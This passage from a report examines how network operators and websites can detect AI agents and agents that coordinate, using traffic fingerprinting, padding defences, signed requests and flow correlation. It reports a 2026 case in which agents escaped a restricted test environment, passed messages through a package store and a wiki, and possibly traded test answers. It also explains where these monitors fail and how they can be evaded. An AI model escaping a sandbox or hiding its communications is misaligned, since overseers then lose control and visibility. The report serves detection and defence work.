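| TFusion, TrafficFormer (each) | 93.3% | 6 | 0 | 65% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 | 92% |

AWF, an early method for recognising websites, was exactly as accurate as a rule that flags nothing, because it caught three malicious runs but also flagged three harmless ones. Tik-Tok, the most accurate method, made four mistakes in total, so it caught at least 16 of the 20 malicious runs.

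YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught almost every attack on the web shop, but none of the runs in which an agent wrote attack code or tried to escape its restricted environment. Attacking a website produces unusual traffic because the agent scans the site and sends it odd requests, whereas the traffic from writing attack code looks like that from any other coding.

Traffic can still reveal some misuse of this sort. Tik-Tok and three other methods did relatively well on all three misuse tasks. Li and colleagues think the useful clues are spread across the whole run, such as repeated attempts to get past a security check, with a call to the model and a change of approach after each one. The five methods that classified each flow separately and then combined the results all did badly, whereas Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok used the packet sequence from the whole run.

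Tuning may also partly explain the low recall. For most methods, Li and colleagues selected the version that was most accurate on a separate set of runs, which favors versions that flag few runs when most runs are harmless. The five flow-based methods raised no false alarms, so they could probably have caught more malicious runs if they had been tuned to allow a few.

The high scores also call for caution. With only 20 malicious runs, a result of 17 out of 20 is statistically compatible with a true recall of about 62% to 97%. The test runs also came from the same 20 tasks as the training runs, and a new kind of misuse could look quite different.

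### Is it an agent at all?

AgentPrint distinguished agents from one another, ANT contains only agent traffic, and the other two studies recorded only traffic to and from language models. None included ordinary software, so none shows that a classifier could distinguish agents from the other software on a network.

Canale and Soulis call two programs behavioural twins if they have the same behaviour but different identities. A program's identity is any text that names a product or service, such as a host name or a range of addresses. Everything else is behaviour, including the number, timing and volume of connections.

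Canale and Soulis admit it is logically trivial that a detector using only behaviour can't separate an agent from its twin, a program that behaves the same way. The practical question is whether real software behaves enough like an agent to confuse such a detector. They tested this on one Windows laptop with synthetic agents, which were short scripts that kept an encrypted connection to a real model service and regularly ran a harmless command. For three of these, they made twins that were identical except that they contacted other services. They also tested five common developer jobs, such as installing packages and building programs, and one script designed to provoke a false alarm from their own detector.

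The simpler of their two behavioural rules flagged any program that had an encrypted web connection and had started a command shell. It caught 10 of the 12 agents, but also flagged 4 of the 9 harmless workloads: the three twins and an ordinary package installation. It also flagged a code editor and the Windows desktop on the same laptop. The stricter rule, which applied only to the kinds of program that run scripts, caught 9 agents and raised the same four false alarms.

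Their own program, Agent Detector, combines behaviour with the identity of the remote service. It caught each of the 12 agents in most of the five repetitions and flagged none of the harmless workloads. These figures are flattering, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, because they had corrected the program after seeing it fail on some of the same cases. It also caught two of the agents in only three of the five repetitions.

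Agent Detector runs on the computer, not on the network. It reads Windows' lists of running programs and open connections, along with configuration files and recent name lookups, so it can tell which program opened a connection. Its success therefore doesn't show that a network observer could do the same. The twins' success against the simple rules doesn't show that a network observer would fail, because those rules ignored packet sizes and timing. The synthetic agents used invalid keys and received only error messages, so there were no streamed responses to recognise. A fairer test of fingerprinting would record real agents alongside real automation on the same network.

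Identity has limits of its own, and some of them apply on the network too:

- Many services share the addresses of a content-delivery network, a company that passes on traffic for thousands of sites. Agent Detector could name such a service only while Windows still remembered the name lookup. In tests with four providers, it could not identify any connection after 295 seconds, although all of the connections stayed open. An operator that logs every lookup on its network would not have this problem, at least until the lookups are encrypted.
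- A relay passes requests on to a model provider under an unrelated name. Agent Detector missed an agent whose relay was written into its code. A network observer with a list of known AI services would miss it as well.
- Agent Detector found an agent with a model on the same computer by the local port it used, a clue that never reaches the network.

Network monitoring works better in other cases. Agent Detector missed one agent that ran for five seconds between scans and another that ran inside a virtual machine. If such agents contact outside services, their packets still pass through the operator's equipment, where continuous recording would capture them.

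### How much do padding and delay hide?

Providers can make their traffic less informative by padding messages to disguise their length, sending several fragments together, or adding dummy packets. These methods come from older work on websites. The most thorough version sends packets of equal size at a fixed rate, which gives strong protection but uses a lot of bandwidth and adds long delays. Researchers studying language models have recently looked for methods with less overhead.

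McDonald and Bar Or tested three such defences against their own topic classifier. The table shows results for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | Classifier score before | Classifier score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Sending five fragments at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | A short wait for the first words |
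| Dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

To test padding, the researchers recorded real traffic from Microsoft's version of the service. They simulated the other two defences on recordings from OpenAI's version. Some other models benefited more. For xAI's Grok 3 mini, dummy packets reduced a size-only classifier's score from 90.0% to 72.1%. Grouping fragments in fives removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested.

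McDonald and Bar Or think that padding probably makes their current attack impractical, even though it lowers scores by only four or five points. Their results for undefended models help explain why. For one model with a score of 93.4%, they project that if one conversation in 10,000 were a target, an eavesdropper could catch 5% of the targets without false alarms. If the eavesdropper caught 10%, only about one flag in 40 would be correct.

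In *A Large-Scale Benchmark*, the typical gap between pieces of a response was between 19 and 52 milliseconds, depending on the model. Sending pieces in groups of five would therefore delay the first piece in each group by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 seconds while the other four arrive. A person reading along might just notice this delay, but it hardly affects an agent, because its program generally needs the complete tool call before it can act.

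Changing the words instead of the packets had a larger effect in one experiment. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* reports that rewording the questions lowered accuracy at identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the setting that controls how random a model's answers are lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. However, the classifier was trained on traffic without these changes, and an observer who retrained it on the altered traffic might recover much of the lost accuracy.

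None of this hides the overall course of a task. The same researchers removed all size measurements from their data on teams of agents, to much the same effect as perfect padding. Using only timing, pauses and the order of events, a classifier still identified the correct task out of ten 54% to 59% of the time, compared with about 86% when it had all the measurements. To disguise the pauses as well, a provider would have to slow the agents down or send dummy traffic while they wait for their tools.

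An operator that wants to monitor its own agents does not control whether other companies pad their responses. OpenAI and Microsoft added random padding after McDonald and Bar Or reported the leak, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had already done so. The padding was meant to protect users from eavesdroppers, but it also makes fingerprinting harder for the operator. The operator can still decrypt the traffic at its own gateway, but an internet provider cannot.

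## Can websites recognise agents, and would signed identities help?

A website can gather much more evidence about a visitor than someone watching encrypted traffic from outside. It is one end of the connection, so it can read each request in full, and it can send the visitor's browser a script that measures the machine and records how the visitor types. In 2026, researchers used this evidence to identify almost every visit by the agents they tested. The defences websites commonly install did much worse, and a few agents got past all of them.

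With a signed identity, an agent's operator vouches for its requests. This would make cooperative agents easy to recognise, but a site would still need other evidence to spot the rest.

### What a site can measure

Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, built decoy websites ("honeysites") and protected nine of them with one or more defences. They sent 12 tools to the sites: three simple download programs, three browser-scripting tools, and six web agents, which read pages, click and fill in forms. They also visited the sites themselves from two computers. In total, they collected 1,383 usable visits, with several layers of evidence about each.

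A site learns the visitor's network address first. Reputation services record whether an address belongs to a data centre and whether people have reported abuse from it. Checking these records works well for cloud agents that don't hide where they run. About 88% of the addresses that ChatGPT Agent used belonged to hosting companies. But the cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, mostly reached sites through household connections, and the reputation service recognised only 1% to 2% of their addresses as hosting. An agent running on someone's own computer uses that person's address.

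The visitor's software then starts the handshake that sets up encryption by listing the encryption methods and options it supports. These lists differ between programs, and a tool called JA4 condenses each one into a short code. ChatGPT Agent had a code that no other tool shared, but agents that drove an ordinary copy of Chrome mostly had the same codes as the researchers' own visits in Chrome.

The request then arrives with HTTP headers, the lines of text sent with every web request. One header names the browser, but the visitor can write anything there. Crawl4AI, another of the six agents, gave an older browser version than the one it was running, which the researchers noticed because a script on the page reported the true version.

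Scripts like this can also read browser properties such as the screen size, the installed fonts and the number of processor cores. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels and 13 cores. This combination is unusual, and a second research team found it independently.

Fayolle and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether each visit came from a person or a tool, and which tool. It was right 59.6% of the time using addresses alone, 45.4% using handshakes alone and 80.6% using both. It was right 93.1% of the time using only browser properties and headers, and 99.3% using all the layers together.

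The last figure probably overstates how well a real site would do. The only people in the data were the researchers, using two Linux machines, so the classifier was never tested against a public with thousands of different devices. It had also been trained on every tool in the test. A clue such as 13 processor cores describes the machines OpenAI happened to use, which the company could change at any time.

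### How a visitor types and moves

Behaviour is harder to collect than browser properties because the site must wait for the visitor to act. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) tested how much behaviour adds to those properties. They built a site with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping, and posting in a forum) and recorded about 1,000 visits by each of seven browsing agents. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers, producing 546 recordings.

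The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, whereas the students' pointers left continuous trails. Some agents pasted text or filled in fields without typing. Those that typed averaged under 10 milliseconds between keystrokes, far faster than any person types. Agents also scrolled in sudden jumps.

Wang and colleagues used these recordings to train a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to distinguish the seven agents from one another and from the students. They then repeated the test with one task left out of the training data. The table shows F1 scores, averaged over the eight groups.

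| Evidence | Tasks seen in training | Task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser properties | 0.822 | Not tested |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.630 to 0.800 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.932 to 0.971 |

The classifier's average recall was 84.1% using browser properties alone, so it mislabelled about 16% of visits in a typical group. It mostly confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome with one another, because they looked identical when run on the same laptop. Its average recall using behaviour alone was 99.94%, or roughly one mistake in 1,500 test visits.

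The combined classifier made no mistakes on familiar tasks, so its measured false-positive rate for people was zero. But the test set held only about 109 of the students' recordings, so this result is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, which would be a serious problem for a busy site. Students are also a narrow sample, and people who use a screen reader or password manager may type and click in ways that look automated.

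The classifier scored lower on unseen tasks because it had partly learned how each agent handles a particular form, and no site can train on every task that visitors might bring. FP-Agent also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance with both kinds of evidence, and about three minutes with behaviour alone, by which time most agents had finished their task.

Behavioural evidence also requires the visitor to use a browser. The OpenAI agents that wrote on DseWiki seem to have used plain page requests, which involve no typing or scrolling. Such visitors are easy to recognise in other ways. Fayolle and colleagues excluded ordinary chatbots from their study because these fetch pages with simple requests that a site can trivially detect or block.

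### Puzzles and other challenges

A site can also test its visitors. A CAPTCHA is a task meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as picking out images. Newer versions, including Google's reCAPTCHA v3, mostly score the visitor in the background. Anubis, a proof-of-work system, makes the visitor's computer solve a calculation, which takes very little computing for one reader but adds up for someone downloading millions of pages. Cloudflare's Turnstile checks the browser in the background and shows a challenge if it finds something suspicious.

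Fayolle and colleagues counted a visit as successful if the agent got through the defence and submitted a form correctly. Crawl4AI only had to read a code from the page instead of submitting a form. The table covers each agent in its ordinary mode. Where they tried several models, "passed" means all of them got through.

| Defence | OpenClaw | Claude for Chrome | ChatGPT Agent | Browser Use | Skyvern | Crawl4AI |
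|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed |
| Prosopo (CAPTCHA) | Passed | One model of two | Passed | Blocked | Timed out | Blocked |
| Anubis | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Turnstile | Passed | Passed | Blocked | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Cloudflare's free bot blocking | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Blocked |

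All six agents also entered sites whose robots.txt file, a public notice of what bots may visit, disallowed them. OpenClaw got past every defence with both of its models, and Claude for Chrome did so with one of its two. Combining Prosopo with Anubis and two simpler rules stopped the same agents as Prosopo alone. The tests date from January and February 2026, and newer models would probably solve more of the challenges.

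### Why recognisable agents still got through

Agents could pass every defence, even though a classifier could identify 99.3% of visits, because most of the defences didn't check for agents. Anubis checks whether the visitor can run a calculation in a browser, and web agents use real browsers. Prosopo tests a skill that some agents now have. Cloudflare's free bot blocking even admitted cURL, a basic download program that identifies itself by name. Fayolle and colleagues concluded that the blocking acted only on traffic from known data centres, and their tests came from university addresses.

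The classifier's task was also easier than a commercial defence's. It was trained on labelled visits from the same tools it was tested on, and its mistakes had no consequences. A commercial defence has to classify unfamiliar visitors, and its customers will complain if it blocks humans.

The most quoted result from *FP-Agent* is that its classifier detected all seven agents while Cloudflare detected only one. Wang and colleagues had trained the classifier on those same agents, and they compared it with Cloudflare's free tools, which are mainly for blocking known AI crawlers and assistants. Manus, the one agent Cloudflare blocked, is listed in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it had identified itself. The comparison still shows that site owners shouldn't expect the free controls to block browsing agents.

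Some agents offer a stealth mode, but in these tests it often made them easier to detect. Browser Use passed reCAPTCHA v3 in its ordinary mode but failed in stealth mode. Its stealth visits came almost entirely from data-centre addresses, unlike its ordinary cloud visits. Crawl4AI passed both reCAPTCHA v3 and Turnstile in its ordinary mode but failed both in stealth mode, although stealth mode did get past Cloudflare's bot blocking. Fayolle and colleagues explain that changing only some of a browser's properties can produce combinations that genuine browsers rarely have.

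OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome were best at avoiding detection, though neither advertised a stealth mode. They ran in a normal copy of Chrome on a normal computer, so they had little to disguise. Agents of this kind are the hardest for a website to recognise before it has monitored their activity for a while.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an agent's operator identify itself instead of leaving the site to guess. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that became a published standard in 2024. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

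1. The operator creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls, usually a fixed location on its own domain.
2. For each request, the agent's software uses the private key to compute a signature. The signature must cover the domain of the site it is contacting, the address of the published keys, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
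3. The software sends the request with three extra headers. They contain the signature, a list of what it covers, and the address of the keys.
4. The site fetches the public key from that address, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature against the request. If anyone has altered a part that the signature covers, the check fails.

Only someone with the private key can make a valid signature, so a valid signature proves that a holder of one of the keys at that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it does not prove who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. For example, a criminal can register a domain, publish a key and sign requests correctly.

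A minimal signature also covers the site's domain but not the page, the type of request or the content, so anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*. On a wiki where agents leave messages, a minimal signature would be weak evidence of who wrote a particular message, but an operator can choose to cover more, including the content.

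If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from its list. Sites that have stored a copy of the list will keep accepting the stolen key until they refresh their copy.

### Who signs in late 2026

Web Bot Auth is already in use but is not yet a finished standard. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for it in October 2025. Slides in IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* record that the group left its first meeting without a clear view of its scope. IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* gives April 2026 as the date for sending the main specification for final review. The group missed that date and adopted Meunier and Major's text as a working draft only on 1 September 2026, according to the IETF history of the document. That draft expires in March 2027 unless the group replaces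 it.

Cloudflare, where Meunier works, already checks signatures for the websites it serves. Its *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that is directed by an end user, runs on a platform that signs its requests, and complies with Cloudflare's policy. OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT Agent, and Fayolle and colleagues observed its signature headers at their honeysites. Google, where Major works, is more cautious. Rijo reports that Google signs only some of its agent's requests, calls the system experimental, and advises sites to keep relying mainly on address checks.

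Wang and colleagues list several other agents that don't sign their requests, including Atlas (also from OpenAI), Comet, Browser Use and Skyvern. It is unclear what share of agent traffic is signed.

Signing does not guarantee entry either. ChatGPT Agent was the only agent in the honeysite study that got stuck at Turnstile in its ordinary mode, even though Turnstile belongs to Cloudflare, the company that has promoted signing most. Browserbase, which rents out browsers for agents, compares a signed identity to a passport and says it is only as useful as Browserbase's partnerships with sites that accept it.

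### If only willing agents sign

Wang and colleagues object that an agent with something to hide won't sign, and Meunier and Major don't really dispute this. Their draft is for honest clients that want sites to recognise them, and it doesn't stop an operator from abandoning a bad reputation and starting again at a new address.

Supporters of signing can reply that it helps indirectly with unwilling agents, because a site that can recognise honest agents can be stricter with other automation. Suppose a site's detector finds 1,000 automated visits a day, of which 50 are harmful. Blocking them all would turn away 950 harmless visits. If 80% of the harmless visits were signed, blocking the unsigned ones or requiring a login for them would affect only 190 harmless visits, and the harmful share of the visits affected would rise from 5% to about 21%.

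This argument holds only if the site can already detect unsigned automation. Most web requests are unsigned, including nearly everything people send from their browsers, and Meunier and Major warn that a site can learn nothing about a visitor from a missing signature. The working group's charter also excludes methods for telling non-participating bots from people. The site therefore has to rely on addresses, browser properties and behaviour, which work worst on agents like OpenClaw that use a person's own browser. People whom the detector mistakes for agents would also get the stricter treatment, and signing does nothing to help them.

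In June 2026, Cloudflare and several browser makers announced work on a protocol to verify legitimate visits by both people and agents (Collins, 2026, *Keeping the internet authentic*). If it succeeds, sites might no longer have to treat an ordinary person's browser as unknown.

The reply also depends on incentives. In slides shown at an IETF meeting, a speaker from reCAPTCHA argued that agents are "guilty by association", because security systems treat automation as a sign of abuse, and that agents will need special treatment to succeed. If so, their operators would have a reason to sign. Cloudflare has offered a faster route onto its approved list to bots that sign. But the incentive is weak while unsigned agents get in anyway, as most did in the 2026 tests. Sites will also hesitate to turn unsigned agents away while many useful ones don't sign.

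Blocking all automated traffic is becoming less realistic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that more than half of the traffic to the sites Cloudflare serves is automated. Cloudflare sells tools for managing this traffic, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but a shop whose customers send agents to buy things can't block every agent without losing those sales.

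A signature gives the site somebody to hold responsible. Cloudflare removed the AI search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots after finding that it crawled sites without declaring itself. Cloudflare also had to write new detection rules to block the undeclared visits, so the penalty still relied on detection. Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces regular checks on whether approved bots obey robots.txt and slow down on request, on the grounds that identity alone doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

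The objection is weaker in cases like the German wiki, where the agents misbehaved but their operator was a company that already signs some of its traffic. A gateway that signs everything leaving the operator's network doesn't need the agents' cooperation. If OpenAI's gateway had done this, and the wiki's host had checked or stored the signatures, the moderator could have known in May whom to contact, and outsiders would not have needed server logs and usernames to connect the posts with OpenAI months later. Traffic from agents that escaped by another route, as some did through the package store, would still have been unsigned.

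### What one site can't see

A site that recognises an agent can tell who is visiting, or at least what kind of software, but not whom the agent communicates with, because the site sees only the requests sent to it. The agent may have just picked up a message from another wiki, and its typing, browser and signature wouldn't reveal this. Direct connections between agents are also outside the IETF working group's scope.

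A site can do better if agents use it as the message board, because it then has a record of who wrote each page and who read it afterwards. Signatures would make that record more reliable, but many agents may share one identity. PPC Land's *cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* reports that Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for running agents, signs with a single key for all its customers, though it plans to give each customer a separate one. With a shared key, two agents leaving notes for each other look the same as one agent returning to its own notes. Even a key for each customer wouldn't distinguish between a thousand agents that belong to the same customer, which was roughly the situation at OpenAI.

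Cloudflare has started to address part of this with a scrambled user number, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without blocking its other users (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The number distinguishes between users, but one user can still run many agents.

Meunier and Major allow for one case in which a site learns about two parties. If an agent visits through a remote browser that another company runs, the agent and the browser can both sign the same request. The site then has evidence that the browser passed on a request with the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised it to do so. The draft does not cover rules for proving that one agent acts on behalf of another.

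Linking an agent's visits across sites would reveal more, but the draft discourages this for privacy reasons. It advises operators to avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers where possible and not to sign information that would let others connect an agent's activity across sites. A company that checks signatures for many websites could still see that the same operator's agents had visited several of them, but not whether the agents had exchanged anything there.

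## Can a network tell that two agents are coordinating?

An operator with a complete and correct list of the agents on its network still can't tell from it which of them are communicating. Two agents that install the same software and two agents that pass messages through the package store can produce much the same traffic, all of it between an agent and the store. To find communication, the operator has to link one agent's traffic to another's. How hard this is depends mainly on what lies between the two agents.

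### Agents that connect directly

Direct connections between agents are easy to detect. The operator draws a contact graph, with a dot for each machine and an arrow wherever one machine opens a connection to another. If the operator knows which machines run agents, it can check every arrow between two of them against a list of permitted contacts. This also works on encrypted traffic.

In *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026) collected the data for such a graph. They ran the parts of a multi-agent system on separate virtual networks and counted the bytes and packets that each part sent to every other part. They mainly wanted to know how a team's organisation affects the timing of its calls to the model, so they ran teams of four agents 500 times in each of three arrangements.

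| Arrangement | Median gap between model calls | Gaps under 50 milliseconds | Most calls in progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 4.49 s | 0% | 1 |
| One agent proposes, the others review | 0.4 ms | 54.9% | 4 |
| All agents message one another | 236 ms | 38.2% | 5 |

An observer who saw only the calls to the model could notice the near-simultaneous calls, but these are weak evidence of coordination. A single agent making parallel calls would also produce them, as would unrelated agents that a scheduler starts together. The agents that took turns were also coordinating, but none of their calls came that close together.

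Contact graphs also miss messages that agents on the same machine exchange without using the network. When messages pass through a central program, the graph shows that each agent contacted the program, but not whose messages reached whom. In Lamagna and colleagues' experiment, such a program dispatched the calls in all three arrangements.

### Matching traffic at two points

If the program in the middle passes messages on immediately, timing can reveal the missing link. A burst of packets from agent A to the relay will be followed by a similar burst from the relay to agent B. Flow correlation looks for this resemblance:

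1. Divide time into short windows. In each window, count the packets that A sends and the packets that B receives.
2. Compare the two series. Then shift one of them by a window and compare again, and so on for a range of shifts, called lags.
3. Keep the highest score, and flag the pair if it exceeds a chosen threshold.

Earlier researchers often used Pearson correlation, which subtracts each series' average before comparing them. Bahramali, Houmansadr and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Traffic Analysis Attacks on Secure Messaging Applications*, used a simpler score on traffic volumes, which also works for packet counts. For a lag of *k* windows it is

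*c*(*k*) = 2 Σ *x*(*t*) *y*(*t* + *k*) / [Σ *x*(*t*)² + Σ *y*(*t* + *k*)²]

where *x*(*t*) is the number of packets A sends in window *t*, and *y*(*t* + *k*) is the number B receives *k* windows later. The sums cover the windows where the two series overlap. The score is 1 if the series are identical and 0 if they are never active together.

Here is an invented example with one-second windows:

| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
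|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets from A | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Packets to B | 1 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| Packets to C | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

A and B score 2 × 20 / (104 + 94), or 0.20, with no lag. They score 2 × 98 / (104 + 93), or 0.99, with a lag of one second, and 0.15 with a lag of two seconds. A threshold of 0.9 would flag the pair at the one-second lag. B appears to have received A's messages a second after A sent them.

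But C also scores 0.97 at a lag of one second, and it may have downloaded two files at those moments by coincidence. Raising the threshold to 0.98 would exclude C, but it would also miss genuine pairs whose traffic the network had slightly distorted. Watching for longer is usually better, since a coincidence is unlikely to last for an hour.

### How well matching works

Most research on flow correlation concerns Tor, which passes each connection through three relays so that no single relay knows both the user and the destination. Someone who can observe the traffic at both ends may still be able to match the two flows, although congestion and delays distort the traffic on the way.

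In *DeepCorr* (2018), Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr trained a neural network to recognise matching pairs of connections instead of using a fixed formula. With about 900 packets from each connection, the network was 96% accurate, compared with 4% for RAPTOR, the best earlier system.

DeepCorr has to run its neural network on every possible pair of flows, which is slow. DeepCoFFEA, from 2022, converts each flow into sets of numbers that are similar for matching flows, and compares those instead. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sped up the comparison by searching only for each flow's nearest neighbours. With about 200,000 flows at each end, this cut the matching stage from 573 seconds to 39. InstantCoFFEA also had slightly higher average precision, 0.96 compared with 0.94, where 1 is perfect.

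In that test, every flow had a partner at the other end. Hong and colleagues then simulated what someone running relays with about 1% of Tor's bandwidth would observe in ten minutes. There were 13,889 flows at the entry side and 36,300 at the exit side, but only 352 true matches among roughly 504 million possible pairs. InstantCoFFEA's score fell to 0.53 and DeepCoFFEA's to 0.42. They conclude that the main obstacle is now the rarity of true matches rather than computing power. An operator looking for a few communicating pairs among thousands of agents would face the same obstacle.

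Messaging apps are a closer match for agents that use a shared service, because the messages pass through the company's servers. Bahramali and colleagues joined 500 public Telegram channels and recorded the time and size of the messages. They then tried to work out which channel a test user they controlled was in from that user's encrypted traffic. With 15 minutes of traffic, they identified 94% of true matches with a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. With an hour, the false-positive rate fell to about one in 20,000.

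So a server in the middle doesn't necessarily prevent matching. But the researchers had advantages that an operator looking for an unknown message board would lack. They knew the channel's pattern because they had joined it, and Telegram delivered the messages almost immediately.

Many messages were also large, since nearly half were photos, which averaged 91 kilobytes. The detectors looked for bursts of full-sized packets and ignored scattered small ones. An average text message was only 307 bytes, which fits in one packet, so the detectors might miss short notes between agents.

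Even small delays made matching harder. When Bahramali and colleagues added random delays averaging one second, the recall of their simpler detector fell from 93% to 86%. They then combined the delays with dummy traffic and trained a new detector on the disguised messages, but its recall was only 15%. All these figures are for a false-positive rate of one in 1,000.

### A message that waits

On a message board, the delay can last hours. Bahramali and colleagues shifted their series in half-second steps over ten seconds, about 20 lags in all. An operator that allowed for delays of up to 12 hours would have to try 86,400 lags at the same step size, and each extra lag is another chance for two unrelated agents to match by coincidence.

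More computing power wouldn't solve this, because the traffic from writing a note and the traffic from reading it may share no pattern. An agent produces one burst of traffic when it writes a note. An agent that reads the note may download a page with fifty others, so the two transfers differ in size. Several agents may read the same note at different times, and some may check the page every few minutes whether or not it has changed.

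The network observer's remaining evidence is that both agents contacted the same service. This is informative only if the service is unusual for them. Every OpenAI agent in the hacking test had a reason to contact the package store, but few had any reason to visit a nearly abandoned German wiki. Even many agents visiting the wiki wouldn't have proved communication, since agents with similar questions can reach the same obscure page through the same search results.

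### Grouping machines that behave alike

Researchers tried to find botnets, which are groups of infected machines that somebody controls remotely, without tracing individual messages. *BotMiner* (Gu, Perdisci and colleagues, 2008) assumes that the bots in a botnet communicate with a control server or with each other, do something malicious, and do both in similar ways.

Gu and colleagues' system groups machines with similar communication traffic, separately groups machines with similar malicious traffic, and then looks for machines that are grouped together both times. Suppose machines A, B, C and D all contact the same unfamiliar server every ten minutes, while C, D and E all scan the network for weaknesses. Only C and D do both, so the system flags them. A and B may just have the same weather app, and E may be running a security check. Gu and colleagues report that, in tests on traffic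 from real networks, the system detected botnets with several different control systems and had a very low false-positive rate.

Some of this reasoning applies to agents. An agent has to contact a message board to use it, and a group that attacks other machines may reveal itself through scanning, as OpenAI's agents did in June.

The assumption about similarity is much weaker. In an office, two computers with different users have little reason to behave alike, so close similarity suggests that somebody controls both. But an operator's agents are already under common control, and copies of one model with similar tasks are likely to contact the same services and take similar steps whether or not they communicate.

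*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* tested whether classifiers could identify which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing from the traffic between one agent and its model. The classifiers were right 66.5% of the time when all the agents talked to one another and 78% when a central planner coordinated them, compared with 10% for guessing. This suggests that two agents doing the same kind of task will tend to produce similar traffic even if they belong to separate teams. The researchers did not observe messages between agents or try to infer how the teams were organised, so the results don't show that an observer can detect communication between agents.

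At OpenAI, this kind of grouping would probably have flagged a large share of the agents in the hacking test. Tens of thousands of agents had the same store and the same kind of task, but only about 1,200 joined the message board. If the system had flagged 20,000 agents, including all 1,200, only 6% of the flags would have been correct.

Grouping can also miss coordinating agents. Bots that receive the same command do much the same thing, but agents can divide up a job, with one searching the web while another writes code, so their traffic may look quite different. Agents that only trade test answers may do nothing that looks malicious, in which case they would not appear in BotMiner's second set of groups.

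An operator that controls its agents could test for communication more directly. It could give a random half of them a shared package store and each of the others a separate copy, and keep everything else the same. If the agents with the shared store became more alike than the others, or began to solve the same problems soon after one another, communication would be a likely explanation. This test would separate the effect of communication from the effect of having the same model and task, but it wouldn't show which particular agents had communicated.

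### Traces from the 2026 agents

Talos, Cisco's security research group, looked for more specific signs in public records of the OpenAI-linked agents. Its paper *The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026) identifies three habits that may carry over to software built for attacks. The agents worked in bursts separated by pauses, gave themselves labels, and stored results where they would persist.

An agent's network traffic comes in bursts and pauses because the agent acts, then waits for its model to respond. A network observer can see this pattern without decrypting anything, but an agent working alone produces it too, so it is better evidence that a machine is running an agent than that the agent is coordinating with others.

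The labels are more useful because they can show how a group has divided its work. Redwood Research reports that the agent that started the main message board in the package store called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task in the hacking test. An investigator with a list of such names could see which agents had related assignments. But encryption usually hides the names from a network observer, and agents can change them at will.

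Agents can share results through stored files even if they are never active at the same time. Here too, the useful evidence is on the service that holds the files, not in the network packets.

Fetterman warns that attackers' systems mostly use purpose-built infrastructure instead of public websites, which removes some of these traces. The OpenAI agents improvised on public sites because their environment restricted them. According to Talos Takes' *What sandbox-breaking AI swarms reveal about tomorrow's cyber threats*, recent intrusions using ARTEX, an agent-based attack framework, show similar characteristics, but the framework's design has removed those restrictions.

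If such agents use a private server but run on a network operator's machines, the operator would see several of them contacting the same unfamiliar address, which is easy to spot in a contact graph. If the attackers run the agents on their own machines, the victim's network carries only the attack, not the traffic between the agents.

### What the operator of a shared service can see

The operator of a package store or wiki has records of who wrote and read what, so it doesn't need to match bursts of packets. It can build a contact graph by drawing an arrow from agent A to agent B whenever B reads something A wrote, no matter how much later B reads it.

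On a package store, such a graph could contain few links from ordinary use. Agents mostly need to download packages that other people published, so it is unusual for one agent to read a file that another agent wrote. On a busy wiki, where everyone reads what others write, most links in the same graph would come from ordinary use.

OpenAI's agents found each other through information of this kind. Redwood Research describes an agent realising that the store's cache contained the paths of files that other users had fetched. The store's administrators could presumably have seen at least the same information.

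The records are less useful when they don't identify individual agents. OpenAI's agents shared a login, so account names alone could not distinguish them. An operator that also runs the network can still tell agents apart by matching the times in the store's records with connections from particular machines. The wiki's moderator could not do this, because the agents there picked their own names and almost all their edits came from one cloud company.

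End-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, removes only some of this evidence. Bahramali and colleagues note that a company running an encrypted messaging app can still see who is talking to whom and when. If agents used such an app, the company could still draw their contact graph.

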